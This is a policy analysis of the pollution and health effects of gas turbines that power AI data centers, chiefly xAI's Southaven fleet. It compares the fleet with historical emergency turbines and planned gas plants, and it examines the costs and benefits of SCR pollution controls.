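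This is the best evidence that power plants came to neighborhoods that were already disadvantaged, but it doesn't prove that redlining brought them. The study had no data on other industry in the 1930s. Appraisers tended to mark down industrial neighborhoods, and companies tend to build power plants on industrial land, so existing factories could explain both the poor grades and the plants. Except for 1970–1999, the difference between D and C neighborhoods was about as large or larger after controlling for residents' income, race and occupation and the age and condition of the buildings. Wealth alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but factories still could.

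Cushing and colleagues also didn't examine who lived near each plant when it opened. They cite earlier research finding that communities of color were more likely to later get hazardous waste sites and coal plants. In California, industry and government officials considered residents' income and race when siting waste-burning plants, to avoid opposition.

There is also evidence of the second history. *Estimating the causal effect of redlining on present-day air pollution* describes a study by Fishback and colleagues of neighborhoods on either side of the borders between C and D areas. Home values fell on the D side compared with the C side, and the Black share of the population rose. Cheap land can attract both power plants and people with few other places to live. Some of the people who now live near plants in redlined areas therefore belong to families that arrived after the grading, and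 perhaps after the plants.

For turbines built in haste, it is clearer whether the residents or the turbines came first. The 2020 census counted the residents of the Southaven hotspot five years before the first turbine arrived, so falling rents after its arrival can't explain who lives there. But older siting decisions still matter, because a new plant can be built where an old one stood, near the same neighborhoods. xAI bought the site of a former power plant, and such sites often have gas pipelines and transmission lines nearby, which gives a company in a hurry a good reason to choose them.

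### Plants that run a few hours and turbines that run all day

Whether the Southaven turbines count as peakers depends on the definition. Cushing and colleagues classified plants mainly by type of machine, counting any gas-fired plant with combustion turbines. GAO classified them by how much they ran, so Southaven's fleet, which averaged 40% of its capacity from April to July 2026, would not qualify.

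Gas peakers and Southaven's turbines without SCR emit about the same amount of NOx per megawatt-hour. The median gas peaker emitted 0.95 pounds (0.43 kg) in 2021, according to GAO, and Qiang and colleagues estimated 0.46 kg for the Southaven turbines. The peaker median was about six times the median for other gas plants. EPA officials told GAO that peakers typically have no pollution controls. Peakers also spend more of their time at partial load, when emissions generally rise.

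The difference is in how long they run. In 2021, gas peakers generated about 561 megawatt-hours for each megawatt of capacity, as much as they would have made in 23 days at full power. Using the Southaven fleet's average emission rate of 0.37 kg, the annual NOx per megawatt of capacity is roughly:

- for a gas peaker, 561 × 0.43 ≈ 240 kg;
- for the Southaven fleet, 0.40 × 8,760 × 0.37 ≈ 1,300 kg.

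A megawatt of Southaven's turbines would therefore emit more than five times as much NOx in a year as a megawatt of peakers. This calculation is rough because it combines a median emission rate with average output. The whole Southaven fleet would emit an estimated 2,100 US tons of NOx a year, 2.5% as much as all US peakers above 25 MW emitted in 2021.

Peakers run on hot afternoons, when people turn on air conditioners and heat speeds up the reactions that form ozone. A ton of NOx from a peaker may therefore produce more ozone than a ton spread over the year. But turbines that run day and night also run on hot afternoons. For harms that depend on average exposure over years, such as early deaths from PM2.5, how long turbines run matters more than when they run.

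Studies of peakers therefore help show who tends to live near machines like these, but living near a peaker is a poor guide to the dose of pollution from a data center's power plant. GAO searched for studies of peakers' health effects and found none. Researchers usually cite studies of plant closures instead, and those are mostly about coal.

Utilities put many peakers inside cities because the power lines into some districts can't carry enough electricity on the hottest days. Data center developers need a large site, a gas supply and fast permission to build, which may lead them to the edge of a city or to open countryside. The disparity that GAO found would apply to data center turbines only where developers choose the same kinds of places as utilities.

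### New York City's 2001 turbines

In August 2000 the trustees of the New York Power Authority (NYPA), a state-owned power company, approved the emergency purchase of 11 gas turbines to head off a power shortage in New York City. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, Eugene Zeltmann of NYPA cited a construction industry group's report that called the turbines "the only immediate potential for additional supply in New York City". The magazine also reports that NYPA began its search for sites from surveys made in 1998.

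The turbines were simple-cycle machines of 44 MW each. NYPA put four on two sites in the South Bronx, three in Brooklyn (two in Sunset Park and one in Williamsburg), two in Long Island City, Queens, one on Staten Island and one in Brentwood, on Long Island. None went to Manhattan. The South Bronx, which got the most, is one of the poorest urban areas in the country. NYPA says it built the plants where limited power lines restricted the supply of electricity.

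New York law required a thorough Article X siting review for any plant of 80 MW or more, including money for groups that wanted to challenge the location. Four of the seven sites had two 44 MW turbines each, or 88 MW in total, and would have needed the review. NYPA made a legally binding promise to keep each pair below 80 MW, and the state siting board agreed that the review did not apply. Gotham Gazette's *Turbine Turmoil*, a contemporary account that called the generators temporary, said the 79.9 MW limit was "not coincidentally" below the threshold. VoltaGrid's recent emissions cap in Texas is similarly set just under the major-source threshold.

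NYPA also assessed the environmental effects itself and concluded that none would be significant, so it did not have to prepare a full environmental impact statement. UPROSE, a community group in Sunset Park, and others sued over both decisions. They lost in the trial court in April 2001, but on July 23 an appeals court gave them half of what they wanted, according to the ruling on FindLaw, *UPROSE v. Power Authority of State of New York*.

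The judges accepted the 80 MW argument because the law did not say whether "generating capacity" meant what a plant could produce or what it was allowed to produce, and they found the board's choice of the second meaning reasonable. But they held that NYPA had not looked hard enough at fine particles. NYPA had assumed that all the larger particles in its estimates were PM2.5 and declared the effect insignificant. The judges noted that particles may do harm at any concentration and ordered a full impact statement.

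They also barred NYPA from continuing to build or run the turbines, but suspended that order until January 31, 2002, because construction was almost finished. The suspension gave NYPA time to do the study, so the neighbors got their review only after the plants were built. In Southaven, too, a judge rejected the legal argument for the turbines, but they kept running.

In January 2002, NYPA described a $23 million program to offset the turbines' emissions. It included pollution controls on 1,000 school buses and eight fuel cells at the city's wastewater plants. NYPA said the program would prevent any overall increase in emissions. That may be right for the city as a whole, but cleaner buses help the turbines' neighbors only if the buses run near the turbines.

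Silvercup Studios, which filmed television series in Long Island City, got a deal unlike any that nearby residents had. It had threatened to drop plans for new studios near two of the turbines, and it settled its lawsuit in 2001. The settlement let the company require NYPA to buy or sell certain real estate at fair market value if the turbines there did not stop by October 31, 2004 and certain other conditions were met. By 2025 it had not formally used that right, according to NYPA's *Small Natural Gas Power Plant Transition Plan* (2025).

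All 11 turbines still run 25 years later. The 2025 plan lists the seven sites at about 460 MW combined, with each pair still at 79.9 MW. The turbines have modern pollution controls, and NYPA has replaced catalysts at the Sunset Park and Long Island City plants since 2020. A 2023 state law directs NYPA to close the plants by the end of 2030, unless closing a plant would cause more than a minimal increase in air pollution in a disadvantaged community or the grid still needs the plant.

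NYPA says neither condition is certain to hold. Its preliminary modeling found that closing all the plants would raise emissions in the city, including in the plants' own neighborhoods, because older and dirtier plants would run more. NYPA owns the plants, so the result deserves some suspicion, but a consultant confirmed key parts of it and the mechanism is plausible. The modeling compared keeping the turbines with closing them, so it doesn't show what would happen if batteries replaced them. An earlier NYPA study found that four-hour batteries could replace any one of the plants by 2030 but not all of them at once, and only if enough renewable power arrived on time.

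The grid's need for the plants has also grown. In 2024 the state's grid operator, NYISO, projected that closing them would leave the city 17 MW short for one hour in summer 2033. By April 2025 it projected a shortfall of 235 to 275 MW between 2027 and 2029 if they closed and a new transmission line from Canada was late. NYPA had signed preliminary agreements for batteries at four of the sites by then, but it planned more studies before deciding which plants to close, as French (2025) reported in *NYPA plans studies before making moves to shut down fossil fuel plants*. In January 2026 its chief executive, Driscoll (2026), told state legislators that NYPA was still working on moving the plants away from fossil fuels.

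Sunset Park also has two floating peaker plants, Gowanus and Narrows. Their owner, a private company named AlphaGen, had given notice that it would shut some of their generators. NYISO's *Updates on Comprehensive System Planning Process* (2026) reports that the grid needs those generators until May 2029 and that AlphaGen withdrew the notices in April 2026. The company now wants to expand the plants and expects permission to run them beyond 2029, according to *Expansion proposal for Brooklyn plants fuels data center fears* (Misdary, 2026). DigitalBridge, a data center investor, has bought AlphaGen's parent company. Residents fear that the plants will one day power data centers, though AlphaGen has announced no such plan. City Limits' *Plans to Repower Two Brooklyn Gas Plants Spark Debate* (2026) reports that in December local officials were asking the state to block the project, while the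 owners argued that the city needs the power.

### Emergency turbines in California and South Australia

A more recent case, in California, involves the TM2500, the turbine model that makes up much of the Southaven fleet. In 2021, under an emergency proclamation, the state certified two TM2500s to run temporarily at an existing power plant. In 2026 they came under that plant's regular license, according to Qiang and colleagues. The license requires them to use SCR and limits their NOx emissions to 2.5 ppm in normal operation, a tenth of the federal limit for temporary turbines.

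The California units stayed after the emergency ended, but only by meeting a strict limit. Supporters of temporary permission would hope for this outcome, which depended on a regulator that required SCR when the turbines became permanent. Mississippi has required no such controls on the mobile turbines it has allowed to stay.

The South Australian government installed nine TM2500 turbines in 2017 as an emergency power plant, after a statewide blackout the year before. It later leased them to private operators for 25 years. By 2022 the operators had moved them to two other power stations, where they went back into service. If the operators keep them for the full term, the turbines will still be running in the 2040s.

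The South Australian turbines were temporary at their first site, which they left within about five years, but they are long-term power plants for people near the two later sites. A limit on how long a turbine may stay in one place, like the 24 months in the 2026 federal standard, could stop a fleet from staying for decades under temporary status, as New York's did. But the owner could still move the same turbines somewhere else.

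### How far three cases go

The three cases show that emergency turbines can remain in use for many years, either at their original site or elsewhere, but not how often this happens. Qiang and colleagues cite the California and South Australian units as examples of turbines that stayed or were moved, and New York's are well known because they are still there. Turbines that a utility rented after a hurricane and returned three months later leave little record, so a list of memorable cases will overstate how often turbines stay in use. A fair estimate would need a record of every turbine that was brought in as temporary and what became of it.

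Governments arranged the turbines in all three cases to keep the public grid running, while xAI's turbines in Southaven serve one company's computers. A government that owns emergency turbines has political reasons to keep them, such as fear of another blackout, and a private company renting turbines doesn't have those reasons. But a private company also has a reason to keep turbines if its grid connection is late, and a leasing company loses money whenever a turbine stands idle.

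New York's emergency turbines have pollution controls and California's must use SCR, so the cases do not show that emergency turbines stay dirty. Qiang and colleagues do not say what controls the South Australian units have. The cases give more reason to worry about which rules apply when a turbine stays or moves than about the staying or moving itself.

Most of the Southaven turbines without SCR will leave in 2027. The company that leases turbines to xAI has the right, under certain conditions, to redeploy those it owns jointly with xAI, so some may be moved to another data center.

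## Whether other gas-powered data centers follow the Memphis pattern

Developers have announced dozens of gas plants for data centers elsewhere, but no national study has measured who breathes their exhaust. Researchers have counted the people living near data centers of every kind and near planned gas plants, but these counts ignore wind. Judging by them, Southaven seems unusual both in how many people live near the turbines and in how many of them are Black.

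### Who lives near data centers of any kind

Most data centers buy their power from the grid, so who lives near data centers is only a rough guide to who lives near gas turbines. Existing data centers are mostly in or near cities, and 38% of Americans live within 5 miles of an operating one, according to the Pew Research Center.

*Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) covers 550 data centers that hold environmental permits. About 4 million people live within a mile of one, or roughly 7,300 per site. These neighbors are disproportionately people of color, but usually no poorer than the country as a whole. They also breathe more NO2, fine particles and diesel soot than the typical American. Those figures include pollution from all sources, and much of it probably comes from traffic and other city sources. The sample includes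 less than a tenth of US data centers and excludes xAI's.

The largest study, *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026), found a somewhat different pattern. It matched 5,105 existing and announced campuses to their census tracts. Tracts that get a data center have had higher incomes on average than tracts without one. The white share of their population has been slightly lower, but in many years the difference was not statistically significant.

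New sites are also becoming more rural. Data centers that opened between 2010 and 2023 are in tracts averaging 1,534 people per square kilometre. The average for those due between 2026 and 2030 is 383, about a fifth of the density of tracts without a data center. Campuses planned for 2028 to 2030 are in tracts significantly whiter than the rest. Their income advantage has also shrunk, because incomes rise from the city to the suburbs and fall again in the countryside.

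Many of these campuses will never open. If developers built them all, data centers would use about 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times one consultancy's forecast of 606. The study also maps the data centers rather than their generators. Colossus 2 and its turbines are about a mile apart and in different states, so the census tract around the data center may not represent the people living near the turbines.

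Data centers in Washington State are only somewhat overrepresented in tracts that score high for pollution and vulnerability. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers* reports that nearly half of 81 data centers there are in tracts scoring 7 or more on the state's ten-point map, but about 40% of all tracts score that high because the map sorts tracts into ten equal groups.

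### Who lives near the gas plants planned for data centers

The closest thing to a national analysis of gas-powered sites is *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), from the Environmental Integrity Project, one of the groups threatening to sue VoltaGrid and Vantage. It lists 74 gas plants of at least 100 MW that developers had proposed but not finished by April 30, 2026. Texas has 32 of them, and the others cluster in Ohio, western Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Wyoming. Developers choose these states for their cheap land, plentiful gas and favorable rules.

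About 563,000 people live within 3 miles of the 67 plants whose exact location is known, or roughly 8,400 per plant. Hampton and Nost found nearly as many, 7,300 per site, within one mile, an area one-ninth as large. Six of the plants have no residents within 3 miles.

The people who do live nearby are poorer than average. Bird and colleagues found that 40% have household incomes below twice the poverty line, compared with roughly 30% of all Americans. This differs from the pattern for data centers in general. But a few populous sites could account for much of the income gap, because the calculation pools everyone near all 67 plants. The report gives figures for race at each plant in a spreadsheet but no overall figure, so it doesn't show whether Black communities are overrepresented.

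Bird and colleagues also found that 62 of the 70 plants with a known county are in counties where life expectancy is below the national average of 77.1 years. This is less striking than it sounds, because large, prosperous metropolitan counties raise the average and most rural counties fall below it. But some of the gaps are large, including 11 years in Mingo County, West Virginia, a mostly white coal-mining county.

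Only four of the plants would be in areas that violate the federal ozone standard, and three more would be within 10 miles of such an area. Most of the others could therefore emit up to 250 tons of NOx a year before needing major-source review.

By the end of April, half of the projects had not applied for an air permit, 24 had a final one and only four were under construction. Where there was no permit application, Bird and colleagues assumed that the developer would install SCR and meet a limit of 2 ppm. On that basis, all 74 plants together could emit about 44,000 tons of NOx a year. The TM2500s at Southaven that have manufacturers' figures emit more than 12 times as much NOx per unit of fuel as this assumption allows, so a few developers copying xAI could raise the total considerably.

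### Four sites compared

The table compares one operating site with three that developers have only planned or begun. The population figures are rounded and cover whole cities or counties, so they are much less precise than the satellite hotspot at Southaven.

| | Abilene, Texas | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Ridgeline, West Virginia | Project Matador, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Operating | Proposed, unbuilt in April 2026 | Has a permit, which opponents are contesting | First stage has a permit, construction begun |
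| People | City of 125,000 | County of 220,000, next to El Paso | County of 7,000 | County of 6,000, near Amarillo (204,000) |
| Race and income | Majority white, poverty slightly above average | Over two-thirds Hispanic, more than a fifth poor | Over 90% white, incomes below average | Mostly white, incomes near average |
| Ozone standard | Met | Violated at the eastern plant | Met | Met |
| Generators | 10 turbines | Two plants, 4.1 GW in total | One plant, 1.6 GW | 141 turbines, 11.2 GW |
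| NOx control | SCR on every turbine | Permit figures imply strong controls | Limit on running hours | Permit figures imply SCR |
| Permit route | State permit | Two separate plants | Minor source | Major source |

Abilene, a campus built for OpenAI, is the best evidence that on-site gas can run cleanly. In stack tests, it emitted less than a twentieth as much NOx per megawatt-hour as Southaven's units without SCR. Using their satellite method, Qiang and colleagues found that the NO2 column at Abilene rose by 0.19 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.51) from April to July 2024 to the same months of 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The rise at Southaven was 1.10.

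The stack tests are stronger evidence for SCR than the satellite result, because the Abilene fleet is small. Ten 34 MW turbines without SCR would emit about 156 kg of NOx an hour at full power. At 40% of capacity, Southaven's average, they would emit about 60 kg an hour, which the satellite might also have missed.

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, is the planned site that most resembles Southaven. It is near a state line and a large city, in a county where most people belong to a minority group, in this case Hispanic. According to Bird and colleagues' figures, its two plants would emit 1,819 tons a year of five pollutants combined, including NOx. At full output, that is about 0.05 kg per megawatt-hour, roughly what Southaven's SCR units emit in NOx alone. The developer must therefore be planning good controls, unusually clean generators or limited running hours.

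Splitting the project into two plants could keep either from counting as a major source. The eastern plant would emit 853 tons of the five pollutants combined and the western plant 966, so each could stay below 250 tons of every pollutant. Together they would emit 1,819 tons, which is more than five times 250, so at least one pollutant must exceed 250 tons. If regulators counted the two plants as a single source, it would be a major one.

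Ridgeline, a 1.6 GW plant in Tucker County, West Virginia, would stand near two tiny towns in a former mining area that now depends on outdoor recreation. Its developer, Fundamental Data, avoided major-source review by promising to limit the plant's running hours. That promise would be hard to keep because data centers need constant power. Under a 250-ton limit, the plant could run at full power for about 13 days a year without SCR, or 40% of the year at the emission rate of Southaven's SCR units. Even at Abilene's rate, it would have to shut down for about a fifth of the year.

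Residents who oppose the Ridgeline plant commissioned a health study, which estimated one or two deaths and up to $35 million in health costs a year from the plant. The number of deaths is plausible given the 4.4 a year estimated for Southaven. Ridgeline's county has only 7,000 people, but most such deaths occur far from the plant.

Project Matador in the Texas Panhandle went through major-source review, and its permit documents allow about 0.03 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. If its 141 turbines ran all year at that rate, they would emit 3,590 tons, well above the estimated 2,100 tons from Southaven's fleet. Even with SCR, a large enough plant can have high total emissions. But the developer, Fermi America, had no major customer when Bird and colleagues published their report, and its chief executive resigned in April, so the company may never build the plant at this size.

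None of the four sites is in a densely populated area that is mostly white. Licking County, Ohio, just east of Columbus, has six proposed gas plants totaling 2.3 GW, more than the Southaven fleet at its peak. Like Southaven, it is on the edge of a city, but it is mostly white, and New Albany, where several of the data centers are going, is one of the state's wealthiest suburbs. The six plants could emit a total of about 4,100 tons of the five pollutants a year. People living nearby need to know that total, which separate permits may not show.

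### Moving the Southaven fleet to other sites

Southaven's turbines stand 1.6 km from Tennessee, and that location might explain the share of deaths that occur outside Mississippi. To test this, Qiang and colleagues modeled the same fleet, with the same emissions and plume heights, at other on-site gas projects whose coordinates are public. They calculated the share of the resulting deaths from particulate nitrate that would occur inside the host state.

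| Site | Distance to nearest state line | Deaths in host state, InMAP | Deaths in host state, AP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven, Mississippi | 1.6 km | 18.2% | 3.1% |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 2 km | 27.5% | 8.2% |
| Abilene, Texas | 198 km | 26.0% | 26.3% |
| Socrates (two sites), Ohio | 126 and 131 km | 52.4% | 26.8% |
| Project Matador, Texas | 132 km | 12.7% | 12.5% |

For each new site, at most about 52% of the deaths occur in the host state in InMAP, and less than 30% in AP4. Modeling the exhaust as released at ground level in InMAP raises Ohio's in-state share to 58%, the highest in any version of the test.

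The share of deaths that occur out of state depends less on a plant's distance from the border than on where people live downwind. In InMAP, a larger share of deaths would occur out of state for Project Matador than for Southaven, although Matador is 80 times as far from a state line. Few people live in the Texas Panhandle, and much of the nitrate forms after the exhaust has left Texas. For the Ohio plant, a larger share of deaths would occur in-state because many people live close to it. Earlier research that Qiang and colleagues cite found that about 70% of early deaths from US power plant pollution occur outside the state where the pollution was emitted.

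The test gives each state's share of the deaths, not the number, so it can't show which site would do the least harm. It covers only five sites, chosen because their coordinates were available. It also moves a fleet that mostly lacks SCR, while many planned plants would have it. With SCR, particles emitted directly from the stack would cause more of the harm, and a larger share of the deaths would occur near the plant.

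Project Jupiter was not in the test, but its exhaust could cross an international border as well as a state line. Ciudad Juárez, a Mexican city of about 1.5 million people, is next to El Paso. An estimate that counts only American deaths would leave out any deaths there.

### Backup diesel generators in northern Virginia

Data centers on the grid also burn fuel on site. Most have backup diesel generators, which operators test regularly and sometimes run when the grid is short of power. In northern Virginia, permits for clusters of these generators allow emissions comparable to those of small power plants, according to a fact sheet from the American Lung Association (2026). Actual emissions are usually much lower because the generators are idle most of the time. The Environmental Protection Network notes that in Han and colleagues' forecast for 2028, more than 90% of the harm comes from the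 power plants that supply the data centers.

The people near these generators are very different from those near Southaven. Loudoun County, which also has the Vantage campus that runs on gas turbines, is among the richest counties in the country, and fewer than one in ten residents are Black.

People near a gas-powered data center may breathe exhaust from both the gas plant and the data center's backup generators. Bird and colleagues found that permits for gas plants almost never include those generators, so the permitted total can understate the pollution neighbors are exposed to.

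### What other sites share with Memphis

Monitoring is likely to be weaker elsewhere. The largest group of proposed Texas plants is in West Texas, which has few air monitors, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Federal rules would not require an NO2 monitor beside a gas plant in a sparsely populated area, and satellites would probably miss the plant's plume if it had SCR. People living near the Southaven turbines noticed them because of the noise, but a remote plant may have nobody close enough to hear it.

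Developers elsewhere are moving fast too, mostly with permits. Ridgeline got its permit about five months after applying. Fermi America announced Project Matador in June 2025 and had a major-source permit for 90 turbines by February 2026. Companies can therefore get permits within months, without an exemption like Mississippi's. That exemption could still spread through a proposed federal rule on nonroad turbines, which might remove the need for site permits and reached the White House for review in October 2026.

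The number and race of the people living near turbines depend on where developers build. If developers keep moving into the countryside, fewer people will live close to the turbines, and in many places most of them will be white. That reduces how many people are at high risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk to each of them, because a family living half a mile from a turbine without SCR breathes much the same exhaust in West Texas as in Southaven if the wind and terrain are similar.

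Smaller places may also find it harder to object. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues expect rural governments to have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with large companies. Near Amarillo, a community organizer told Bird and colleagues that employees of neighboring businesses are not allowed to speak out against Project Matador. In West Virginia, a 2025 state law barred local governments from using zoning to control data centers. Fundamental Data told US senators that it chose Tucker County partly because of the lack of local zoning and permitting rules.

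## What pollution controls would cost, and who gains without them

SCR would remove about 90% of the NOx from the Southaven turbines that lack it. Whether it is worth the cost depends mainly on how many years of cleaner exhaust a regulator counts and whether the regulator includes the benefits to people in other states.

### The EPA's case against SCR on most turbines

The EPA rejected SCR for most turbines in its January 2026 standard mainly because of its cost. The equipment costs about the same whether a turbine runs for 1,000 hours a year or 8,000, so each ton of NOx removed costs more when a turbine seldom runs. Commenters told the EPA that SCR could cost more than $20,000 per ton. They also objected that it takes up space, requires operators to handle ammonia and works poorly when loads change.

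SCR also releases about a tenth of a ton of ammonia for every ton of NOx it removes and lowers a turbine's efficiency by about 0.3%, according to EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026).

Power companies have mostly accepted these drawbacks. Between 2020 and 2024 they built 77 small and medium simple-cycle turbines, a size range that includes trailer-mounted units, and 69 of them had SCR. Industrial companies fitted it to only 3 of their 24, though the EPA thinks its records miss some. Under the new standard, the EPA expects only large turbines in constant use to have SCR. Nearly all turbines in that group already had it, so the agency assumed that the rule would not require any of their operators to buy it.

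The agency put no dollar value on the health benefits of cutting NOx, although it did for its stricter 2024 proposal. It now argues that its earlier dollar figures for PM2.5 and ozone gave the public "a false sense of precision", because a national average value per ton ignores local weather and population, and the harm is less certain where the air already meets federal standards. It will report only tons of emissions until it is confident in its methods.

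The criticism of national averages is fair because a ton of NOx does less harm in the sparsely populated Texas Panhandle than in Memphis. That difference is a reason to use local models or publish a range, not to leave the benefit out, which amounts to counting it as zero.

### Why the time horizon decides the answer

Qiang and colleagues used the EPA's own costing method to work out what SCR would cost on 29 of the Southaven turbines that lack it, with 891 MW of capacity between them. They then compared the cost with the deaths that the cleaner exhaust would prevent. Leaving out ammonia slip, the calculation is:

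benefit-cost ratio = (yearly health benefit × A) ÷ (purchase cost + yearly running cost × A)

A converts a yearly sum over a given number of years into its value today. At a discount rate of 7%, it is 0.93 for one year and 12.4 for 30 years. The other inputs, in 2019 dollars, are:

- a purchase cost of $96.7 million, if the turbines had SCR from the start;
- a running cost of $5.3 million a year;
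- 916 metric tons of NOx removed a year, worth $23.8 million in avoided deaths.

The yearly benefit falls to about $19.4 million after discounting, because some of the deaths would come years after people breathed the exhaust. The rest is arithmetic:

| Years counted | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18 million | $102 million | 0.18 |
| 2 | $35 million | $106 million | 0.33 |
| 10 | $136 million | $134 million | 1.02 |
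| 30 | $241 million | $162 million | 1.49 |

The operator pays most of the cost up front, while the benefits arrive year by year. The benefits of SCR on a new turbine therefore exceed its cost only after nine or ten years, and a regulator who counts only a one- or two-year stay will always reject it. Leaving out property taxes and insurance raises the 30-year benefit-cost ratio to 1.62.

The cost per metric ton depends on the horizon in the same way. It is $13,100 to $14,300 over 30 years, and the same inputs give about $64,000 over two years and $119,000 over one.

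The 30-year figure equals about $14,300 to $15,600 per US ton in 2024 dollars, still well below the commenters' $20,000. Running hours could explain the gap, since the cost would rise above $20,000 a ton if the 29 turbines ran half as much. The commenters' figure is therefore plausible for a plant that runs only at peak demand, but a data center without grid power needs its turbines day and night.

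The case for a long horizon is that turbines have long working lives. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which leases turbines to xAI, spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts. Its contract to power this data center initially runs for seven years, and its two latest contracts with other data centers run for ten, with options to extend. The EPA assumed a 30-year life when it judged whether SCR was worth requiring in general, but it defined the temporary category by how long a turbine stays at one site.

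Qiang and colleagues assume that the SCR equipment moves with the turbine and works as well at the next site. Dismantling and transport might shorten its life, and the next site might have fewer people downwind.

Adding SCR later costs about 25% more than buying it with the turbine, and takes 12 to 14 years to pay off. Over the time the Southaven units have left on site, the benefits would be less than 8% of the cost. A turbine that enters service without SCR may therefore never get it, because at each new site a regulator could correctly conclude that the turbine won't stay long enough to justify a retrofit.

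### How firm the 30-year result is

Each row below changes one assumption in the 30-year calculation.

| Assumption | Ratio of benefits to costs |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.49–1.62 |
| Discount rate of 3% instead of 7% | 2.11–2.37 |
| Steeper link between PM2.5 and deaths | 2.89–3.16 |
| Ozone benefits added | 1.81–1.98 |
| Ammonia slip of 2.8 ppm | 1.20–1.31 |
| AP4 model instead of InMAP | 2.05–2.24 |
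| EASIUR model instead of InMAP | 0.52–0.56 |
| Only deaths in Mississippi counted | 0.27–0.29 |

A lower discount rate raises the estimated benefits because it gives more weight to deaths avoided decades from now. Even with the steeper link between PM2.5 and deaths from the 2019 study of US adults, the two-year benefit-cost ratio is about 0.65. Ammonia slip reduces the benefits, but they would still exceed costs with slip of up to about 5 ppm, nearly twice what the permanent plant's permit allows.

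Of the three models, only EASIUR estimates that the benefits are lower than the costs. Its 36 km grid squares are far coarser than InMAP's, so it is probably the least reliable near Memphis. But its estimate shows that the result depends on how a model calculates the conversion of NOx into particles, and nobody has checked that calculation at this site.

The ratio also depends on location. If the same turbines stood at Abilene, it would be 0.95 to 1.04, and at Project Matador in the Texas Panhandle, 0.82 to 0.90. At a 3% discount rate, it would be above 1 at both sites. Judged by avoided deaths, SCR therefore roughly breaks even in thinly populated places.

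Gauld and colleagues' satellite analysis suggests that the turbines emit about four times as much NOx as Qiang and colleagues estimate. If so, SCR would prevent about four times as many deaths for little extra cost. The two-year benefit-cost ratio would then be roughly 1.3, and SCR would be worth buying even if the turbines stayed only temporarily.

Counting only deaths in Mississippi has a bigger effect than any other change in the table. SCR on the 29 turbines would avoid $4.3 million of harm a year inside the state but cost $5.3 million a year to run. A state regulator who weighed costs only against the health of Mississippi residents would therefore reject SCR even for a permanent plant, which is a reason to have a federal requirement.

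Counting deaths in every state raises the ratio about 5.5 times, but only to 0.18 for a one-year stay, which still isn't enough. Extending the horizon from one year to 30 multiplies the ratio by another eight or nine.

### Whether on-site gas is worse than the grid

In Qiang and colleagues' comparison, the fleet's NOx does about 3.6 times as much health damage per megawatt-hour as the regional grid's, but the fleet's total damage is about the same as the grid's because the grid still burns coal.

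With SCR on every turbine, the fleet's total damage would fall to 40 to 49% of the grid's in the main model. It stayed below the grid's in all 32 combinations of models and assumptions the researchers tried. It also stayed below when they added ammonia slip at the levels the permanent plant's permit allows, though in one case it reached 96% of the grid's.

On-site gas is therefore worse than grid power for NOx when the turbines lack SCR, and worse for the people who live beside those turbines. It hasn't been shown to cause more deaths nationwide, and it is probably not worse than grid power when the turbines have SCR. The comparison leaves out carbon dioxide, which would count against the turbines because simple-cycle machines emit more of it than efficient gas plants do.

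In August 2025 xAI could not have drawn this much power from the grid, or it would not have needed the turbines. Its realistic choices were to run turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), run them without it, or wait. Using SCR would have avoided nearly all the harm from the fleet's NOx.

The site is now connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid. The company expects to cut the number of turbines to 21 and then to 12 by the end of the year, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall*. That will bring real relief to the neighbors. But replacing the turbines with today's grid power would save few lives overall, because coal plants elsewhere would pollute more. If the company keeps to the state's deadlines, none of the 12 turbines left in January will have SCR, because the authorization for the units that have it ends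 on December 31.

### What the company gained

The purchase price of SCR is small for the company. Equipping the 29 turbines would have cost about $116 million in 2024 dollars. Pandey and colleagues estimate revenue of $10 to 12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a data center drawing the fleet's average output of 590 MW would take in $116 million in about a week.

Delay matters far more. If waiting for SCR had held up the data center by one month, xAI would have lost about $500 million in revenue, while the deaths avoided by SCR are valued at $24 million a year. Even if only a fraction of that revenue were profit, a company would have little reason to wait unless a regulator made it. From the company's point of view, the cost of delay is the largest omission from Qiang and colleagues' cost-benefit analysis.

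But SCR does not always cause delay. Seven of the first eight turbines at Southaven, all delivered in August 2025, arrived with it. In 2021 the staff of California's energy commission recommended letting two TM2500s run temporarily at the Greenleaf plant on the understanding that the operator would add SCR as soon as practicable. Both had it by January 2025. The two California units that later became permanent already had SCR by July 2022, when stack tests measured 1.8 and 2.1 ppm of NOx. Southaven's most common turbine is the same model, so the obstacle to SCR there was not technical.

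### What the governments and residents gained

The firmest figure for a local gain comes from Southaven's own documents. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) reports that the city gave MZX Tech a 51-acre site that city police had used, and received 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million to build new city facilities. The company plans a data center of about 660,000 square feet on the 51-acre site, directly across from the turbines. "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse," said Charlie Hoots, who is worried about the turbines and was the only alderman to vote against the design.

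Other gains are promises or general claims. SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI removing temporary turbines from Southaven data center* (2026) reports that the project in DeSoto County is worth $20 billion, but investment on that scale goes largely into computers made elsewhere. Data centers across Mississippi advertise jobs and investment, and Elon Musk has announced two more at Southaven, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). Memphis's mayor credits data centers with bringing in tax revenue, according to *Memphis Mayor Confirms That Data Centers Bring Prosperity* (Curtis, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall.

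The table shows these gains beside the main estimate of deaths from the fleet's NOx. The damages are the value placed on those deaths, not money that anyone receives.

| Place | Known or promised gains | Share of deaths | Damages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | $40 million and 69 acres for Southaven; jobs and investment | 18% | $9 million |
| Tennessee | Tax revenue for Memphis, a quarter of it for nearby neighborhoods | 35% | $17 million |
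| Other states | No local taxes or payments | 47% | $23 million |

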